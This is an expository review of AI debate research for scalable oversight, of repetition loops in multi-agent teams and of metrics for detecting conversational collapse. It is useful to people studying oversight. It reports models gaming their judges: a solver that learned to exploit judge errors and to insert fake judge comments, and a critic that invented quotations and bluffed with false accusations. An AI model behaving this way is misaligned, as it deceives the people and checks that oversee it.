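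In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with models. Two copies of a model read a story and argued for opposing answers, using quotations that a program checked against the text. The debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 150 words per message. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. For comparison, some judges had no help, and others questioned a single model, called a consultant, that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

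| Judge | No help | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This result supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the opponent can quote text that disproves it.

The number of rounds mattered less. When Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, judges did best after one or two, and weaker judges became less accurate after the second. This may be because the judge mostly lacked information, which a debater can supply by quoting the decisive passage in its first message. Later messages may then only give the judge more to read.

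### When the judge has the same information

Debate helps a judge less when the debaters have no text that is hidden from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. On the tasks without hidden text, debate gave the judge little or no advantage over answering the question directly.

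With newer debaters, people seem to benefit more than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each copy wrote three messages of up to 100 words. Human judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

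The comparison is less clear because the groups started from different levels. The people who read debates started below 50%, so they would have improved even if the debate had only led them to guess at random. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), gives some support for the main finding. Human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

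Model judges had mixed results in Carro and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Using several model judges didn't reliably help either. When copies of one model discussed their verdicts, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. A panel of judges can therefore conform much as agents in a cooperative debate do.

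*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a model judge. One copy of a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and another copy said whether it agreed. Both then argued their positions, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the judge's score improved compared with hearing only the proposer. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

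| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a reliable gain, the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The large Qwen gain also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

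### Whether a second reply helps

Elasky and colleagues also removed the later speeches, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening position. This made no measurable difference to the judge's performance. Kenton and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that the number of turns had little effect. One independent criticism may therefore be enough for judging a finished solution.

*MADRAG* (2026) describes an essay-scoring system in which an advocate presents an essay's strengths, a skeptic replies, and a judge gives a score. Adding a second round of debate sharply reduced the agreement between the judge's scores and the reference scores. The paper suggests that longer debates become wordy, drift and introduce contradictions, but the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the drop.

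A rebuttal can help when a judge chooses among many solutions. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Arcadia Alignment (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and measured how often the judge's preferred solutions were correct. When the judge saw only the solutions, selecting more strongly for its approval sometimes led to worse choices, because the judge favored solutions that merely looked good. Adding a critic reduced this problem. Letting the proposer reply to the critic further improved the choices on programming problems and visual puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs.

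A debate also uses more computation than a single solution, so Arcadia Alignment tested whether this explained the benefit. It gave the proposer extra reasoning tokens to match the length of the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on programming problems and puzzles, but the extra reasoning did better on formal proofs. However, the critics couldn't reason privately before writing. They often raised several mistaken objections before finding a real flaw, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them.

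The most relevant evidence for scalable oversight comes from training models to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems. The model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticized the solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct, and its votes determined the rewards for both roles. The researchers used the answer key to measure accuracy but not to train the debaters.

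Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and her accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. Debate therefore helped mainly by preventing the later decline, which matters because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

With the normal judge, letting Alice reply to Bob gave no advantage. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was more reliable when Alice could reply, and her accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and no reply. Letting Alice reply may therefore matter most when the judge can't solve the problem itself, which is the situation debate is meant for, though even with her reply the exchange is only three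 messages long.

### New arguments or more text

Accuracy alone doesn't show why extra rounds often fail to help. The debaters may have nothing new to add, or the judge may be unable to use what they add. These experiments provide little direct evidence about how many arguments in later rounds are new.

The evidence from transcripts is mixed. With the weakened judge, Alice's reply contained bold text, capital letters and accusations against Bob, yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read the reply than when it saw only Bob's criticism. A message can therefore improve a verdict even if much of it is rhetoric. Ki and colleagues attribute Llama 3's lower accuracy in longer cooperative debates mainly to "dead loops", in which the discussion stopped making progress. They didn't report how often this happened, and their agents weren't rewarded for defeating each other.

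Extra text can affect the judge even if the debaters' arguments remain good. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favored longer arguments, so they set strict word limits. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* (2024), Zachary Kenton says that which debater had the last word can also influence models. A fair test of debate length should therefore vary the number of rounds while holding the total number of words constant, and change who speaks last.

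### Do opposing goals prevent agreement?

Agents can drift towards agreement even when they are assigned opposite positions. Ko and Geiping's agents became more agreeable over 20 turns despite their assigned positions, although they had no judge to convince. Carro and colleagues thought that models trained to be truthful might also drift towards a shared position in their judged debates and express it in different words, so they required each debater to keep its arguments consistent with a broader view of the topic. They don't report how often the debaters would have converged without this rule.

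*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) measured how likely debaters thought they were to win. In one experiment, five models took part in 28 four-round debates, and their average confidence rose from 49.7% at the start to 58.6% by the closing statements. Only one side can win, so an average above 50% means the debaters were overconfident as a group. Hearing the opponent's arguments evidently didn't make them doubt their own side, but confidence in winning doesn't show whether their arguments improved.

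Agreement can still be a good outcome in a judged debate. In Irving and colleagues' game, both agents can choose the same answer, and neither has to defend a claim it believes is false. The researchers hoped training would lead both to tell the truth. A critic that agrees with a correct solution also gives the judge useful information.

Training debaters to win can remove this information. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2026), Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later. One version of his prompt instructed him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because his reward depended on the judge rejecting Alice's answer.

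Suppose 70% of Alice's solutions are right, and Bob objects to all the wrong ones and to 10% of the right ones. When he objects, the probability that the solution is wrong is 0.30/0.37, or 81%. If he objects to every solution, that probability stays at 30%. The judge then learns nothing from the fact that Bob objects and has to evaluate the objection itself, which weaker judges find hard.

Opposed rewards therefore seem to keep agents from agreeing too easily, but they can make them disagree automatically instead. A monitor that checks only for convergence would not detect a critic that always objects.

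### What debaters learn from self-play

Training debaters against copies of themselves can make them more useful to a judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes an experiment that trained Llama models to debate. Debate was the only oversight method tested in which stronger debaters significantly raised the judge's accuracy.

But a debater that learns which arguments win may also learn to make the same ones every time. Reward training can concentrate a model's outputs on a few high-scoring answers, and in a debate the judge determines which arguments score highly. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments show signs of this. Late in training, Bob relied on two main strategies: pointing out steps that Alice had skipped or not justified, and complaining about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. Bob learned the same behavior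 whether he was prompted to be an honest broker or to attack the solution.

With the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations, falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and using capital letters to emphasize his accusations. In early tests without a word limit, his criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues mention similar work by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms even as the solutions became more accurate.

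An opponent can also keep a model from developing a narrow habit. When Alice trained alone with the normal judge, she learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. When Bob criticized her solutions during training, she didn't develop this habit, although she still took mathematical shortcuts.

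Irving and colleagues worried about another form of instability, in which honest debaters forget how to answer dishonest ones and then lose to them. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training against each other. They found no clear cycling, and both players seemed to stop improving after some early progress.

These observations show that trained debaters can come to rely on a few strategies, but they don't establish how few. The researchers described the strategies from a partly automated reading of the transcripts and didn't report a measure of variety. A critic that keeps pointing out skipped steps may also be making a different and valid point about each solution. Repetition is a greater risk in long debates, where a critic with only a few ways to attack would have to keep finding new things to say. The trained debates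 ended after one or two replies, before this could become a problem.

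## Repetition in agent teams that carry out tasks

Trained debaters stop after a reply or two, but agents that write software or run a business together may exchange hundreds of messages. They also change things outside the conversation, such as files, orders and prices. A loop therefore costs money and can leave the task unfinished.

### How a team gets stuck

MAST, a taxonomy that researchers at UC Berkeley published in 2025, lists ways in which multi-agent systems fail, from ignoring another agent's input to stopping too early. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies it to agents that carry out investigations with tools. Three of the failures can produce loops:

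- step repetition (15.7%), in which an agent repeats earlier steps without making progress
- failure to recognize that the task is complete (12.4%)
- loss of conversation history (2.8%)

These percentages are probably shares of all failures found, not of all runs, because far more than 15.7% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs contained repetition.

An agent chooses each step from the text in its context. If a step changes nothing, that text stays almost the same, so the agent may well choose the same step again. An agent that has lost part of its history may reread a file because the record of the first reading is gone. Agents that don't detect that they have finished still have to send a message, so they thank one another, as the reviewers in *MARG* did, or keep revising work that was already right.

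Lost history may cause more loops than its small share suggests. Someone labeling a run can easily see that an agent repeated a step, but not that it did so because it had lost the record of the first attempt.

Repetition isn't always a fault. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* suggests that some repetition is a natural part of exploring a problem. For example, an agent has good reason to reread a log after restarting a server. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a more recent taxonomy, covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same behavior occurs in successful runs.

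### A designer and a programmer

In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents talk for up to 10,000 iterations to see what they would do if nothing stopped them. The Designer made design suggestions, and the Programmer was supposed to reply only with C code. Their whole task was to "Write a mathematical game of Fibonacci". The researchers tested 12 combinations of seven open models and ran each combination twice, with similar results.

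The table shows whether each pair produced the game and for how many iterations it repeated itself. The Designer's model comes first.

| Pair | Correct game | Repetitive iterations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1 | from first to last iteration | 7,655 |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 | lost after 3 iterations | 9,678 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 | lost after 21 | none |
| Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.3 | lost after 69 | none |
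| Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 | never | 9,730 |
| Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 | never | 748 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and MiniCPM | never | 306 |
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.2 | never | 92 |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3 | never | 92 |
| Gemma 3 and MiniCPM | never | 29 |
| Gemma 3 and Gemma 2 | never | none |
| Gemma 3 and Gemma 3 | never | none |

The only pair that kept the right solution was also one of the most repetitive. Of the four pairs that avoided repetition, two lost a correct game and two never had one. One of the four, the pair of Gemma 3 agents, finished by saying goodbye to each other.

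The four pairs that found the solution all did so in the first iteration, so stopping there would have given four correct games instead of one. Pairs usually lost the solution because the Designer brought up a related topic. Its role may have encouraged this, since an agent whose job is to make suggestions has to suggest something even when the program already works. Becker and colleagues' debaters were in a similar position, because every prompt told them to improve the current solution.

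Basu and colleagues also measured how closely the Programmer's messages matched the Designer's. They used BLEU to measure how much of the Programmer's wording came from the Designer's last message, and ROUGE to measure how much of the Designer's message reappeared in the reply. Both scores are 1 if the Programmer sends the message back unchanged. For the two DeepSeek-R1 agents, both stayed at 1, a sign of verbatim copying.

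The researchers regard high but changing overlap scores as a sign of stable collaboration. They found this pattern in the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 pairs, but neither pair ever wrote the requested game. High overlap is also an odd sign of good teamwork when one agent is supposed to write suggestions and the other only code.

Compilation rate was also a poor guide to success. Every C program from those two pairs compiled. The two DeepSeek-R1 agents had a compilation rate of 3.29%, mostly because their later messages contained no code. They already had the program and were sending each other instructions for compiling and running it.

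The experiment used a single, loosely defined task, so it is weak evidence of how often such teams succeed in general. A token limit may also have made the agents lose track of the task. The researchers set the limit at 4,096 tokens, which they considered enough to preserve the full history, but thousands of messages would not fit. If the limit applied to what the agents could read, the original request may have been cut off early in the longer conversations.

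### Why a record of past actions isn't enough

Agents that use tools can get stuck without a partner. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, studied single agents that solve a task through a series of tool calls, and gave a definition of a loop that a program can check. They record each step t as a pair

xₜ = (aₜ, oₜ)

where aₜ is the tool call, ignoring differences in spacing and in the order of its arguments, and oₜ is what the tool returned. A step is a looping action if the same pair has occurred before in the run. If an agent makes the same call but gets a new result, as when it checks whether a download has finished, the step doesn't count.

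In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for the next unvisited server and got the position 3,0. It later ran the same search twice more and got 3,0 both times, because it had never marked that server as visited.

Such loops became more common when the agent could see less of its history. On CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tasks with tools, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it could read its full history. It looped in 57.3% of runs when the software shortened the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, keeping the task and the six latest messages and replacing the rest with a summary by the same model. With a threshold of 2,048 tokens, the rate was 64.7%.

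To test whether missing records caused the agent to repeat calls, the researchers removed its most recent completed call from the history at 300 points where it was about to act. The agent repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present.

The researchers tried several forms of summary that list every action, but the agent still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs. A ledger of actions already tried had the highest rate, slightly above that of an ordinary summary. In about a quarter of the runs with ordinary summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

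These results are compatible, because a small risk at each step adds up. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating itself at every step, a run of 12 steps would contain at least one repeat about a third of the time. A record of past calls may also encourage repetition through self-conditioning, the tendency of text to make similar text more likely, since it gives the agent examples to copy. The experiment with deleted records suggests that this effect is usually weaker than the benefit of knowing what has been done.

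### Learning from the recovery

Chen, Singh and colleagues therefore changed the model instead of its memory. Their method, DeLoop, builds training data from the agent's own runs:

1. The agent works on training tasks with summarized history, and a program marks every looping action.
2. For each one, the program looks further along the same run for the first action that is different and doesn't loop.
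3. It pairs the two actions with the history just before the looping action. The looping action is the bad example and the later one is the good example.
4. If the agent never got out of the loop, the program discards the case.

In the server case, the repeated search is the bad example and marking the server as visited is the good one. The method needs no answer key or grader, and a run can provide useful pairs even if the agent failed the task.

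The model then goes through preference training on these pairs. For a good action g and a bad action b, training reduces the quantity

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(g)/π₀(g)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here π₀ is the probability the original model gives an action, π is the probability the trained model gives it, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. L falls when the good action becomes more likely, or the bad action less likely, than it was in the original model. The weight β was 0.05.

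The table compares each model before and after training, with summaries at 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Runs with loops | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

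Before training, Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, failed 85% of its runs with loops and 68% of those without. If the loops had caused that whole difference, removing nearly all of them should have raised its success rate by roughly nine points, but it rose by less than one. Hard tasks probably cause both loops and failure. For the three other models, success rose by 5.6 to 7.2 points, so loops do seem to have caused some of their failures.

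The training also made the agent more likely to stop. At 250 points where the original Qwen3-8B had looped, the researchers let each version of the model choose one action. The trained model repeated the looping action 6.0% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the original, and declared the task done 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.6%. It was no more likely to choose the action that had eventually ended the loop. Some of the reduction in steps may therefore come from giving up sooner, which is still useful if the agent would have spent those steps repeating a search.

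The bad examples were essential, because a model trained only to imitate the good actions still looped in 37.7% of runs. A version trained with additional pairs from other kinds of tasks also looped less in four other environments, though by varying amounts. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the loop rate fell only from 96.5% to 83.5%, and the share of tasks solved fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

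### Failure without repetition

Agents can also fail at long tasks without repeating themselves. In the simplest model, an agent gets each step right with probability r and must get all H steps right, so it succeeds with probability rᴴ. At r = 0.95, it completes 81% of four-step tasks but 44% of 16-step tasks.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on tasks of different lengths. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain of items, inspecting one at a time to find the next. Seven of the nine models solved every two-step version, but none solved more than a third of the 16-step versions. DeepSeek-V3 solved all the two-step and four-step versions, 67% of the eight-step versions and 27% of the 16-step versions.

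If DeepSeek-V3 had a constant chance of success r at each step, a 27% success rate after 16 steps would imply 72% after four. The actual rate after four was 100%, so its reliability seems to have dropped as the task went on. Mittal found a similar decline across the longer runs, with accuracy per step falling from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. An early mistake could cause much of this decline, because every later step builds on it. In 21% of runs, the agent also wrote something the software couldn't read as a valid action.

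In separate tasks, such as tracking several account balances, shortening the history made accuracy fall faster with each added step. This agrees with the DeLoop results and suggests that cutting old text to save money can hurt performance.

The size of the decline is less reliable. The results for the chain task are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts for each figure. Most of the models were small or old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and Mittal notes that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling rapidly. The study's projections for much longer tasks also don't follow from its formula. It gives an average r of 0.61 and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

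### Agents running a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop in which a version of Claude called Claudius sold snacks and other items to the company's staff. In the project's second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model and set it sales targets. The two agents discussed strategy in their own channel.

Staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had chatted all night and turned to "eternal transcendence". The messages were still partly about business. After 12 hours and 47 minutes, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius replied with an ultimate final confirmation that included a list of metrics. Each message was supposed to be the last, but each received a reply. Anthropic compares the conversations to the "spiritual bliss" state of Claude Opus 4. They probably ran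 on for a similar reason, since few customers would have interrupted them at night.

The manager was also a weak check on the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80% after the manager started, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this partly to the two agents running on the same model and so having the same blind spots. An agent that designed merchandise worked out better, possibly because its job was clearly separate from the shopkeeper's.

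Stronger prompts eventually stopped most of the night-time rambling. They may have worked better here than in the experiments with GPT-5.2 because the agents had a real business to return to in the morning. Anthropic doesn't give the wording of the new prompts. It also doesn't say how many nights were affected, so the case shows that working agents can drift in this way but not how often.

### Duplicate posts on Moltbook

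Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site where only AI agents post, opened in January 2026 and contains a great deal of repeated text. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 34.1% of all messages in the first three and a half days were exact duplicates. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) found that 32.9% of 370,737 sampled posts from the first 12 days had the same title and body as another post. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that 51.2% of comments were copies, and that one comment appeared 10,637 times.

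Long conversations probably didn't cause most of this apparent large-scale collapse, because the site had hardly any. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply, and no thread went more than five levels deep. Two of the most common messages advertised a cryptocurrency, which suggests that people had set up agents to post advertisements.

Some of the text looks like the output of a model stuck in a loop. One four-word phrase repeats so often that its word pairs occur about 81,000 times. Even here, Holtz couldn't determine from the posts whether a model had broken down or someone had posted the text deliberately, because outside observers can't see the agents' instructions.

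The sets of words in two messages that weren't exact copies overlapped by only 4% on average. If the agents had been converging through conversation, one would expect many near-copies and paraphrases.

The early figures may also be unrepresentative. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers the site until October 6, 2026, reports 4.19 million posts and a drop in weekly active agents from a peak of about 124,000 to less than a tenth of that.

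### What tools and tests can change

In a closed loop, agents base every new message on text they have already written, but running a test adds text they didn't write. If a program fails to compile, the compiler reports an error on a particular line, which gives the Programmer a reason to change that line. The next result is different, so the agents have new text to work from when they choose their next step. Once the tests pass, the agents also have a reason to stop, which they lack when their only evidence is each other's approval.

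Basu and colleagues compiled the programs only afterwards, so their agents never saw an error message. They cite earlier research by Kjellberg and others in which access to a compiler made models significantly better at producing programs that run. At the shop, one of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer. But better tools and newer models arrived in the same period, so the effect of the rule alone is unclear.

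A tool helps only if it returns something new, so an agent stuck in a loop has to do something that changes the next result. The agent on the server grid got the same feedback each time. Chen, Singh and colleagues also tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. The agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker.

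The test must also check what the task requires. If the only test had been whether the code compiled, the pairs of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 agents would have passed every time, although none of their programs was the game they had been asked to write.

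## Detecting collapse, and what a detection implies

An agent team without a useful test needs another way to detect that its conversation has stopped producing anything new. Most of these methods measure how similar texts are. Hamilton used one in 2024 to look for mode collapse in single models.

Hamilton wrote 1,458 prompts by combining two phrasings with three options for each of six features of the author, the intended reader and the story. Three OpenAI models each wrote one story per prompt. OpenAI trained the oldest, davinci-instruct-beta, to follow instructions using examples. It also trained the next, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. It trained the newest, gpt-3.5-turbo, further for conversation.

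A program then grouped stories that shared vocabulary. It found no coherent topic in most stories by the two older models. It found many specific topics in the stories by gpt-3.5-turbo, such as one with the words "kofi, tree, village, man", and these topics appeared regardless of which author the prompt requested. Hamilton concluded that the newest model could adopt fewer perspectives. In this analysis, more topics indicate more repetition, because a topic appears only when many stories share its words. Kong and colleagues used a different kind of topic model, in which fewer topics meant less variety.

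The result matters for social scientists who use models to imitate groups of people. Hamilton warned that asking gpt-3.5-turbo to write as someone from a particular group may give less accurate samples than GPT-2 or GPT-3 would. But the study didn't test GPT-2 or the original GPT-3, or compare any of the stories with human writing. The study is therefore better evidence that the stories became more alike than that they became less accurate.

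### Why copies are not separate voices

A debate among copies of one model has the same problem. A designer can tell three copies to argue as a farmer, a banker and a nurse, but if the model writes much the same text for any author, the three will sound alike.

Later results partly support this. Nguyen and colleagues' agents became alike despite their professions, but some roles in Chen and colleagues' experiments produced more varied proposals than others.

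Copies of the same model also give different answers by chance. In Hao and colleagues' study, five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 21% of questions. Copies are therefore more like one person answering the same question several times than like several people.

It is less clear that RLHF causes the narrowing. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, had already described very similar answers from text-davinci-002 to odd questions such as "are bugs real?", although Hamilton knew of no earlier report of mode collapse in language models. Conjecture's follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that those results did not reproduce in text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The problem was more common in text-davinci-002, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning instead.

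A reader of the follow-up objected that text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT were still strikingly narrow. For example, they kept writing rhyming poems even when the user had asked for poems that didn't rhyme. Both observations could be true, because Conjecture measured how concentrated a model's output probabilities were, and a model can spread probability over many possible next words and still rhyme every time.

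### Repeated word sequences and compression

The simplest detectors count repeated sequences of words. "Thank you all, thank you all" contains five pairs of neighboring words. "Thank you" and "you all" each occur twice and make up four of the five, so the repetition rate is 0.8. This method needs only the transcript and easily finds verbatim loops, but it misses paraphrases. The rate also rises with the length of the text, because names and common phrases recur in any long conversation.

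A file-compression program gives a similar measure without requiring a choice of sequence length. It replaces repeated stretches of text with short references to their earlier occurrences. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so more repetition gives a higher ratio.

A reader of the informal self-play experiment from February 2026 compressed its transcript files and posted the ratios. The table shows some of them.

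| Transcript file | Compression ratio |
|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 57.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning (four files) | 17.0, 24.2, 42.9, 53.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (two files) | 12.5, 15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (two files) | 10.9, 11.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with GPT-5.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 1.2 |

The ranking roughly fits what people saw in the transcripts, where Trinity and the early OLMo models repeated themselves word for word more than the others. But the ratios aren't comparable enough to rank models that are close together. The four OLMo files differ by a factor of three, although they come from the same stage of training. The ratio for Llama 3.3 8B is so low that its file was probably almost empty.

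Two equally severe loops can have very different compression ratios just because one runs longer. Suppose a 1,000-byte message compresses to 300 bytes, and each exact repeat adds almost nothing to the compressed size. The ratio is about 33 if the agents send the message 10 times and about 100 if they send it 30 times.

The self-play and mixed-pair files may also differ in what they contain. Ordinary English text compresses to perhaps a quarter or a third of its size, and the mixed-pair files are consistent with that, with compression ratios between 3.2 and 3.8. Nearly all the self-play files have ratios above 9, even when the conversation was fairly varied, which suggests that they contain more conversations or store some text more than once. Until someone rules out such differences, it isn't safe to conclude from the low ratios, as another reader did, that conversations between different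 models are the richest.

For a fair comparison, the reader would have to remove the formatting, cut every conversation to the same length and compress each one separately, because compressing several together mixes repetition within a conversation with similarity between conversations.

### Similarity between consecutive messages

Another approach is to compare each message with the one before it. Tim Kellogg and Strix, an AI agent he built, have used this in experiments where a model talks to itself. In *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?*, Strix (2025) describes similarity scores that climb towards 1 when the model receives no outside input.

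*Collapse Dynamics* (Strix, 2026) defines a stretch of conversation as collapsed if the similarity between consecutive responses stays above 0.9 for three or more messages. The table shows the average share of each conversation that met this definition.

| Model | Runs | Share collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 3 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 3 | 49% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0% |
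| Ministral 3B | 3 | between 0% and 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 61% |

Strix concludes that reasoning before each reply prevents collapse in Qwen3-8B. The difference is large, but there were only three runs per condition, and *Collapse Dynamics* doesn't say whether the comparison included the reasoning text. If it did, the reasoning could have made messages less similar even if the replies kept repeating. Strix also gave Llama a persona and a memory to see whether a stable identity would help. Llama did worse with only these two than with no identity.

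The rule's results depend on how the program computes similarity, which *Collapse Dynamics* doesn't specify. *Does AI Get Bored?* (Kellogg, 2025) contains a good test case, in which the model Kimi K2 kept responding to a countdown. In one message, it acknowledges that 6 hours and 49 minutes remain and offers to set a reminder or help pass the time. In another, it acknowledges that 6 hours and 26 minutes remain and asks whether the user wants to do something specific or is "just counting down". Kellogg presents this as an intense collapse, but the cosine similarity of the two messages' word counts is only about 0.55. Their embeddings would probably be more similar.

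Comparing only consecutive messages also misses loops with more than one step, such as Naomi and Donovan's two alternating messages. A program can catch such loops by comparing each message with several before it.

Successive messages can also be very similar when agents are making real progress. If an agent fixes one line of a 200-line program and sends back the whole file, the new message is almost identical to the old one, but the program may now work.

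### Vocabulary growth

Two statistical laws describe how people and models use words. Zipf's law relates a word's frequency f to its rank r, where the most common word has rank 1:

f ∝ 1 / rᵅ

A higher α means that a few words make up more of the text. Heaps' law describes how the number of different words V grows with the length of the text n:

V = K × nᵝ

Doubling the length of a text multiplies its vocabulary by about 1.52 if β is 0.6 and 1.41 if β is 0.5.

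Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, combined these laws with other measures into a single score for conversation quality. They paired eight small open models in every combination, including each model with itself, and ran 5,760 dialogues of 10 turns. They prompted the agents to solve a puzzle together, to outwit an opponent in a negotiation, or to chat with no agenda. The table shows the averages.

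| | Cooperation | Competition | Casual talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE score | 0.163 | 0.155 | 0.247 |
| Zipf exponent α | 2.03 | 1.97 | 1.90 |
| Heaps exponent β | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.637 |
| Different words | 1,059 | 1,163 | 1,699 |

Casual talk was the most varied by every measure. The paper's abstract emphasizes that vocabulary expanded under cooperation, but cooperation's β was barely higher than competition's and lower than casual talk's. Cooperation may have scored lower than casual talk partly because the agents had a subject, and agents who talk about a puzzle will keep using the word "puzzle". The prompt didn't contain an actual puzzle, so the experiment can't show whether repetition made the agents worse at solving one.

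The formula for the score is

CORE = (H / log Kₘₐₓ) × (1 − R)ᵅ × (1 − S)ᵝ

H measures how evenly the dialogues are spread over clusters of similar conversations, and dividing it by log Kₘₐₓ scales it to a maximum of 1. R is the share of word sequences that occur more than once, and S is the average cosine similarity between consecutive messages. If H / log Kₘₐₓ is 0.8, R is 0.5, S is 0.6, α is 2 and β is 0.6, the score is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.577, or about 0.12.

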